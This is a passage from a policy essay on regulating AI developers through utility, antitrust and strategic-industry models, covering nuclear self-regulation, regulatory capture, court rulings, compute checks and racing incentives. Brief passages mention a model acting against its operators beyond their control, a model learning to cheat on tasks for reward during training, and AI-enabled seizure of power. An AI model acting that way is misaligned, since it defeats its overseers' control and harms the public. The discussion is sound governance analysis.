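Competition among certifiers could improve testing, but it could also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and the Cato Institute wants a common federal minimum. Either would depend on officials who could recognise a bad test, so the government would still need much of the expertise that private testing was meant to save it from hiring.

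### Why peer pressure worked for nuclear operators

The best-known success of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded in December 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that March. Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

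The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' main motive, the fear that another accident at the worst plant could shut down all the others. They also had little to lose by sharing what they knew. Most had exclusive territories, so they did not lose customers when a neighbour improved, and utility commissions generally let them recover safety spending through their rates.

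A government regulator also backed up the peer pressure. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a harsh report on its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell steeply during the 1980s, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so the decline cannot be credited to INPO alone. Neither INPO nor the commission caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in time. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

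AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers, so one that delays a model may lose sales to a rival. Their research secrets are also more valuable than a utility's maintenance records. Peer pressure might therefore get them to share information about attacks on their systems, but it is less likely to make a developer hold back a profitable model.

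### The case for a new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart compare current AI policy to "technical debt", the extra work programmers create for themselves later when they patch old code instead of rewriting it. They propose a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. An agency that only tested models would miss many problems in these areas, such as a cloud provider denying a rival developer access to chips.

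One agency would also have to settle conflicts between its own goals. Releasing a strong open-weight model, for example, might lower prices but also help criminals. Separate agencies would argue about such a conflict in public, while a single agency might settle it quietly in favour of whichever goal its leaders preferred.

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, suggests a five-member body that could demand reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, but is unsure whether it should license AI companies. Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, prefers a full department. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks Congress is unprepared and should quickly appoint a temporary bipartisan commission to work out solutions. The commission's work could lead to a better law, but the present system of case-by-case decisions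 would continue during another year of study.

### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, particularly to keep out competitors. Companies have more reason than customers to fight over the rules. Suppose a rule that blocks newcomers costs each of 200 million customers $3 a year and earns each of three companies $200 million. A company could sensibly spend millions defending the rule, but no customer would spend more than $3 to fight it.

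The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares for four decades, is a standard example. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. The board had no authority over flights within a single state. In 1974 a 338-mile flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost $18.75, while a regulated 399-mile flight between Boston and Washington cost $41.67.

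Congress began removing controls on airlines in 1978, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had chaired the board, calculated that the average fare per mile fell by 30 per cent between 1976 and 1990, after inflation. Better aircraft had already been lowering fares before 1978, so deregulation does not explain the whole fall. Many new airlines started, but most failed or merged, and the three largest now hold most of the market.

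The board's end is harder to reconcile with Stigler's theory. Under Kahn, the board had begun approving discounts and new routes before Congress acted, although most large airlines opposed deregulation. High fares had not made the airlines especially profitable either, because they competed by adding flights, which left planes half empty. Capture is therefore a strong tendency that determined officials can reverse.

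For AI, the airline history is mainly a warning about letting regulators decide who can enter the market, such as through licences for models or certificates for data centres. A captured regulator that controls licences can shut a startup out, while one that neglects an equal-access duty leaves the startup no worse off than before the duty existed.

### What the usual remedies have achieved

Public majorities on boards are one common defence against industry influence over a self-regulator. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police those dealers, had failed to do so and that the dealers had too much influence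 over it. The SEC required it to include more public representatives in its governance.

In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it replace its board's public majority with an industry majority of one or two governors, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now control enforcement decisions. Those are reasonable points, but FINRA's members still have an interest in lenient rules. Lawmakers who want a lasting public majority on an AI regulator's board should put it in the statute, so that the regulator can't ask an agency to waive it.

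A second remedy restricts officials' ability to take jobs with companies they have regulated. The evidence on such job changes is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined firms defending clients against the SEC had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. A long ban could also discourage AI engineers from working for a regulator.

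Most states also pay a consumer advocate to oppose utilities in rate cases. This gives customers professional representation, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis still found billions of dollars a year in excessive returns. The Washington Examiner article suggests that any compulsory AI self-regulator should expire after five years unless it can justify its existence. That would force a review, though established companies that liked the system would lobby for its renewal.

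### Dismissing commissioners

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons the law required. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power, which includes writing binding rules for companies and deciding cases against them. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on to create independent agencies.

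The decision casts doubt on similar removal protections at dozens of agencies, including the federal energy commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court exempted the Federal Reserve on the same day because of its distinct history, which an AI commission would not share. State utility commissions are unaffected because they do not exercise federal executive power.

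This limit most threatens federal price-setting and licensing, because a president could dismiss a commissioner who refused to help a favoured company. Congress could still prevent the president's party from acting alone on major decisions, for example by requiring four of five commissioners to agree and limiting each party to three seats. The supermajority requirement could also stop the commission from acting in an emergency.

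Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organization could recover some independence because the president could not remove its board. That independence may not survive a court challenge. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 on the removal of members of a nominally private board that oversees accountants, it treated the board as part of the government. An AI board would look more like a government body if Congress named its first independent governors, as Thomas suggests it might. Even if the board were protected from removal, the president could still dismiss the head of the agency that approves its rules and budget.

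### Clear authority from Congress

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* in January 2025, when it struck down net neutrality rules that the Federal Communications Commission had based on the Communications Act of 1934.

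Equal-access or price rules for AI would face the same risk if an agency based them on an old telecommunications or trade law. A compulsory self-regulatory organization created by executive order would have an even weaker legal basis, because a president cannot normally give a private body power over companies that refuse to join. Ramzanali's cloud bill largely avoids the problem by setting out the duties in the statute.

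### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no law authorised the seizure and Congress had decided in 1947 not to give presidents that power. The case is the main obstacle to a president who wants to take over an AI developer by executive order. Congress could still authorise a takeover, as it did before the government took control of the railways in 1917.

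Even with authority from Congress, the government must pay just compensation for property it takes. This makes full nationalisation expensive and threatens Senator Sanders's plan to acquire half of each large AI company without payment. The bill calls the transfer a tax, which normally needs no compensation. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government took raisin growers' property when it required them to hand over part of their crop. AI companies would make the same argument about their shares. The government could reply that the companies would issue new shares, so no investor would surrender an existing one.

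Other tools carry less legal risk. Price controls have to meet the *Hope* standard for fair returns. A separation law would let owners keep the proceeds of any sale, though a short deadline might lower the price. The Court upheld one such law, the railways' commodities clause, in 1909. Requiring providers to offer equal access for reasonable payment is also fairly safe. In 2021 the Court ruled that California had taken farms' property by giving union organisers a right to enter, but it distinguished businesses that are open to the public, and cloud providers already offer their services to customers.

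### Free speech and equal access

Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for further analysis. The majority also wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed.

A cloud provider would struggle to use that reasoning against an equal-access duty, because renting out chips expresses no message. The Court also considers a law's purpose. In January 2025 it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, because the law was meant to protect national security, not to control what users said. Similar reasoning could support a separation law meant to prevent conflicts of interest.

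The objection is stronger for models. A developer can argue that it expresses its own values when it trains a model to give some answers and refuse others. Courts would probably uphold a duty to sell Windsurf the same model on the same terms as other customers, because it would leave those answers unchanged. But a duty to supply the model without its trained refusals would change what the model produces, and that kind of rule is the most vulnerable under *Moody*. The Court has not decided whether a model's output counts as its developer's speech. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wrote separately that the Constitution may give less protection when a company leaves choices about content to an AI system.

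## Would these models make AI safer?

Legislators designed utility rules to prevent overcharging and favouritism, and defence rules to protect the state's secrets and supplies. Advanced AI could do other kinds of damage. Criminals might use a model to attack hospitals or make a biological weapon. A model might act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. A company or government might use AI to seize power. Changing who owns AI, or whom its owners must serve, could reduce some of these dangers and increase others.

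### When a utility may refuse a customer

A duty to serve has never covered every customer in all circumstances. An electricity company can disconnect someone who doesn't pay, tampers with the meter or has dangerous wiring, though it usually has to give notice first. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility in Memphis had to give customers a chance to dispute a bill before it cut them off.

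Telephone law is a closer precedent for AI. Under a 1961 federal law against interstate betting, a telephone company must cut off a line once a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line to send gambling information. The customer gets reasonable notice and can challenge the cutoff in court, and the company owes no damages for obeying.

A duty to serve can also force a company to take risks it would rather avoid. In 2009 Union Pacific asked the federal railway regulator to excuse it from carrying chlorine on long routes to buyers who had nearer suppliers. Chlorine can form a deadly gas cloud, but the regulator refused because a railway has to carry dangerous goods that meet federal safety rules. Public safety then depends on those rules, and the United States has detailed rules for chlorine but not for AI models.

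Anthropic faced this kind of decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts that the company gave access to only a handful of critical-infrastructure companies, so that they could strengthen their systems before criminals attacked them. Anthropic also committed $100 million to help them.

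A strict equal-access rule would have forbidden the restricted release, since other companies could not buy the model at any price. But if developers can choose their customers freely, a security company outside the programme might have to compete with one inside it, and would have nobody to appeal to. Despite the restrictions, unauthorised users also gained access to Mythos within weeks, according to reports that Just Security cites.

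### An exception for dangerous capabilities

A law could require equal access and still allow releases like this one. It might let a provider refuse, limit or delay service only when it meets all of these conditions:

- **Danger.** A test that the regulator recognises shows that the model, or the amount of computing power requested, could substantially help someone cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure.
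- **Published criteria.** The provider has published what a customer must show about its identity, security and intended use. Whether the customer competes with the provider cannot be one of the criteria.
- **Equal treatment of its own businesses.** The provider applies the same criteria to its own commercial teams and to companies in which it has invested.
- **Safer alternatives.** The provider offers any safer version that it can reasonably supply.
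- **Review.** The provider gives the customer and the regulator written reasons within seven days. The refusal ends after 90 days unless the regulator renews it.

In an emergency, the provider could cut off a customer immediately and give its reasons afterwards.

| Refusal | Result under this exception |
|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the general public | Allowed, if it publishes its criteria and follows them |
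| Anthropic withholds Mythos from a qualified security company that competes with one of its partners | Not allowed |
| Anthropic withdraws Claude from Windsurf because OpenAI might buy the company | Not allowed |
| A cloud provider refuses a very large order from a customer that hides its owners | Allowed, if that much computing power could train a dangerous model |

Thousands of companies might meet reasonable criteria for access to a model like Mythos, and each new customer is another place it could leak from. The regulator might therefore need to limit how many companies get access and decide who goes first. Hospitals and power companies would have a better claim than a large customer of the developer's other products.

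The exception would allow a company to withhold a dangerous model but not require it to. A careless developer could still sell such a model to anyone, and preventing that would take risk regulation. Just Security proposes that regulators test models before release and have the power to pause those that cross defined thresholds.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a way to enforce a pause. Developers would register each frontier model with the government, and businesses would face penalties for buying access to an unregistered one. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the model's registration, and business customers would have to stop using it. A suspension would be compatible with equal access because it would apply to all customers alike. It would do little to stop criminals who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

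### Checking customers at the cloud

Governments already require banks to check their customers and keep records to prevent money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for companies that supply computing power. These companies would protect models from theft, record how much computing power large customers use, verify who the customers are and what type of work they run, and cut off customers who break the rules.

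Providers already collect much of this information because they bill customers by how many chips they use and for how long. The checks would focus on the few customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of chips for about three months. Software could then look for signs of training, such as steady chip use and little internet traffic.

In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten model designs a customer was running. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider uses software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time to check 10,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs. The software would catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 500 harmless jobs. Staff would have to investigate every flagged job, perhaps by asking customers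 for confidential details.

A customer could also avoid detection by splitting a training run among several providers, as money launderers split large deposits. No single provider would see the whole run, so a public body would have to combine the providers' records.

The main American attempts to make such checks compulsory have stalled. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump cancelled the order a year later. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required similar checks for large computing clusters. Some developers now check customers voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for government identification before they could use its most advanced models.

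Structural separation would make these checks more trustworthy. A cloud provider with its own model could see from its records when a competitor was about to finish a training run, and might check its own team less strictly. An independent provider would have neither conflict of interest. This is one of the stronger safety arguments for Ramzanali's cloud bill. But the bill exempts private clouds, so a developer that owned its data centres would have no outside provider to check it. Heim and colleagues would apply the checks to internal use as well.

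### Does competition make developers reckless?

Separation, equal access and interoperability are meant to help more companies compete, but that competition might also encourage developers to take risks. Suppose two developers share a market worth $10 billion in profit. Each can launch a new model immediately or first spend two months and $500 million testing it. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one tests, the other launches first and takes $7 billion, leaving $3 billion for the developer that tested.

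Suppose also that each untested model has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident so serious that the government closes the market, which would cost each developer $5 billion. Every untested launch then costs each developer $500 million on average. The table shows one developer's expected profit.

| | Rival tests | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $4.5 billion | $2 billion |
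| Developer launches at once | $6.5 billion | About $4 billion |

Each developer earns more by launching immediately, whether or not its rival tests. Both therefore skip the tests and expect to make about $4 billion each, instead of the $4.5 billion each would make if both tested. A protected monopoly would not have this problem, because it would lose no customers by waiting and an accident would cost it the whole $10 billion. Testing would cost it $500 million and save it $1 billion on average.

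In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a more general model and found that additional competitors can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that developers may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, which is a possible drawback of laws that make developers publish details of their models.

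In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Equal access could add to this pressure by narrowing the gaps between competitors. A developer with a three-month lead can spend two months on tests and still launch first, but not if its rivals get chips sooner and cut the lead to one month.

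However, a monopoly is cautious only about its own losses. If the chance of an accident in the example were 4 per cent, testing would save the monopolist an average of $400 million, which is less than the test costs. It would launch without testing even if an accident would cost everyone else $1 trillion, an average loss of $40 billion.

A monopoly also removes several outside checks:

- Regulators would have no similar model for comparison, so they would find it harder to tell whether a failure was avoidable.
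- Customers who distrusted the developer could not switch to another.
- Employees who objected to its conduct would have fewer places to work.
- Officials might hesitate to suspend the only model that hospitals and the armed forces could use.

Protecting one American developer would not end foreign competition either, because the best Chinese models are only months behind.

A law requiring both developers to test would be a simpler solution to the race in the example than a monopoly. Each would earn $4.5 billion, and neither could gain by skipping the test. The same rule could work with eight developers, although inspectors would have more companies to check. It would not bind developers abroad, so some pressure to skip testing would remain. But the number of competitors matters less for safety if all of them have to meet the same minimum standard.

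### Safety at nuclear plants after deregulation

When American utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent producers, critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety to increase profits. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors sold with the change at those the utilities kept. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as better equipment. The method assumes that safety would have changed in the same way in both groups without the sales.

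The study covered unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. Hausman reports that, relative to other reactors, all of these fell at the reactors that utilities had sold, although the estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Over the same period, the sold reactors increased their output by more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Hausman attributes the safety improvement to owners' incentives, arguing that independent owners have a good reason to prevent unsafe events because they lose revenue in a shutdown.

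Later research makes it less certain that deregulation made reactors safer. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their result is not evidence that deregulation made reactors more dangerous. Hausman published a reply to their criticisms.

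The gain in output may also depend on American conditions. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the comparison to 38 countries and found large improvements in reliability in the United States and Canada but modest or no improvements elsewhere. Benson measured how much of the time reactors could run, not how safely they ran.

These studies show that companies can pursue profit without becoming less safe when accidents interrupt their income and a strong regulator can shut them down. They are much weaker evidence about companies racing each other, because a reactor owner doesn't win the whole market by restarting before another plant, and the owners were running established technology. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and warns that strict safety regulation remains necessary because limited liability would protect owners from paying the full cost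 of a catastrophe.

An AI developer may lose little when someone misuses its model, because it can keep selling the model to everyone else. The 45-day suspension proposed in the FRONTIER Act would bring the developer's incentives closer to a reactor owner's. A developer that earned $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $1.2 billion during the suspension, while the maximum fine for one violation of California's law is $1 million.

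### The slowdown lawsuit

Developers might instead agree among themselves to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging them to cooperate on slowing development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

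The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, because antitrust law allows competitors to reach the same decision independently. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements show that the executives supported an essay's idea, but not that they promised to delay a model. It would also be difficult to prove what subscribers lost.

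If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, safety might be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous for an industry. Sharing information about attacks or methods of testing models would carry much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates.

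Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Some senators had tried to put an antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

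Federal officials were suspicious too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also suggest how to structure safety talks.

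Many antitrust specialists think companies can cooperate without a new antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

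Of the agreements developers could make, a joint promise to test could do the most for safety, but it also most resembles a cartel. In the two-developer example, it raises both companies' profits. A joint promise to hold back cheaper models could do the same, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies delayed a release for safety or money. If officials set the delay and apply it to everyone, the companies don't need a private agreement.

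President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. Until a government is willing to set the delay, the best compromise may be supervised talks with officials present, published records, and no discussion of prices or customers. The Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements of this kind.

### What access rules leave out

A customer can have fair access to a badly designed service. Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* that utility law deals well with who can use infrastructure but poorly with how companies build it and what goes into it. For example, utility regulators have traditionally left electricity companies much of the choice between coal and hydropower. Environmental law limits pollution, and other rules protect critical infrastructure from failure.

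Cohen applies this to AI training data, much of which comes from online platforms designed to hold people's attention and sell advertising. Cohen believes this is why models present invented facts as true and produce antisocial content, and that equal access would only spread those faults to more customers. Cohen would require developers to disclose how they assemble their datasets. They would also have to exclude paid promotion, data on what keeps users engaged, and material from coordinated fake accounts, much as regulators remove hazardous chemicals from supply chains.

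Utility regulation can cover design if legislators want it to. Many state commissions inspect gas pipelines, and many states make electricity companies buy some renewable power. But legislators had to add those duties, which supports Cohen's point that a duty to serve does not make a service safe.

Cohen's proposed remedy is less complete than the criticism, because a model trained on clean data can still learn to cheat on a task during reinforcement learning if cheating earns a reward. A safety regulator would therefore have to examine the whole training process.

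### Powerful AI in a government's hands

Strategic-industry regulation creates a different danger because it can give a government powerful AI with few outside checks. Rulers who wanted to break the law have usually needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who could stop them if enough refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to replace those people would remove this protection, so a small group could seize power from inside a government or a company.

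Treating AI as a strategic industry could make it easier for someone to seize power. Priority orders can give the executive branch computing power before anyone else, secrecy can hide what officials do with it, and export controls can keep other users from getting a model. A supplier that refuses a government request may also lose government business. Anthropic's exclusion from defence work, for example, gives other suppliers a reason to drop their limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which would help someone seize power.

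Leaving control with companies is also unsafe, since their executives are unelected and could abuse the same technology. Just Security argues that democratic societies should not have to rely on corporate leaders' moral restraint. Governments are at least checked by courts, legislatures and elections. Both courts in the Anthropic dispute reviewed the Pentagon's reasons, although one upheld the exclusion. But judges and journalists have much less chance to intervene when they don't know a system exists.

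Congress could allow strong security controls but divide the power they create. It could ban particular uses by law, buy models from several developers, and have inspectors outside the military chain of command keep records of how officials use the models. It could also give courts and its own auditors access to models of similar ability. Each extra group with access would make leaks more likely.

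Equal-access rules could also make newspapers, opposition parties and the governments of small countries less vulnerable by barring developers from cutting them off for political reasons. But these rules normally cover only what a company sells. A developer could keep its best model for itself or supply it only to the state, and nobody else would have a right to use it. To limit that power, Congress would have to require developers to report such models to someone outside the executive branch.
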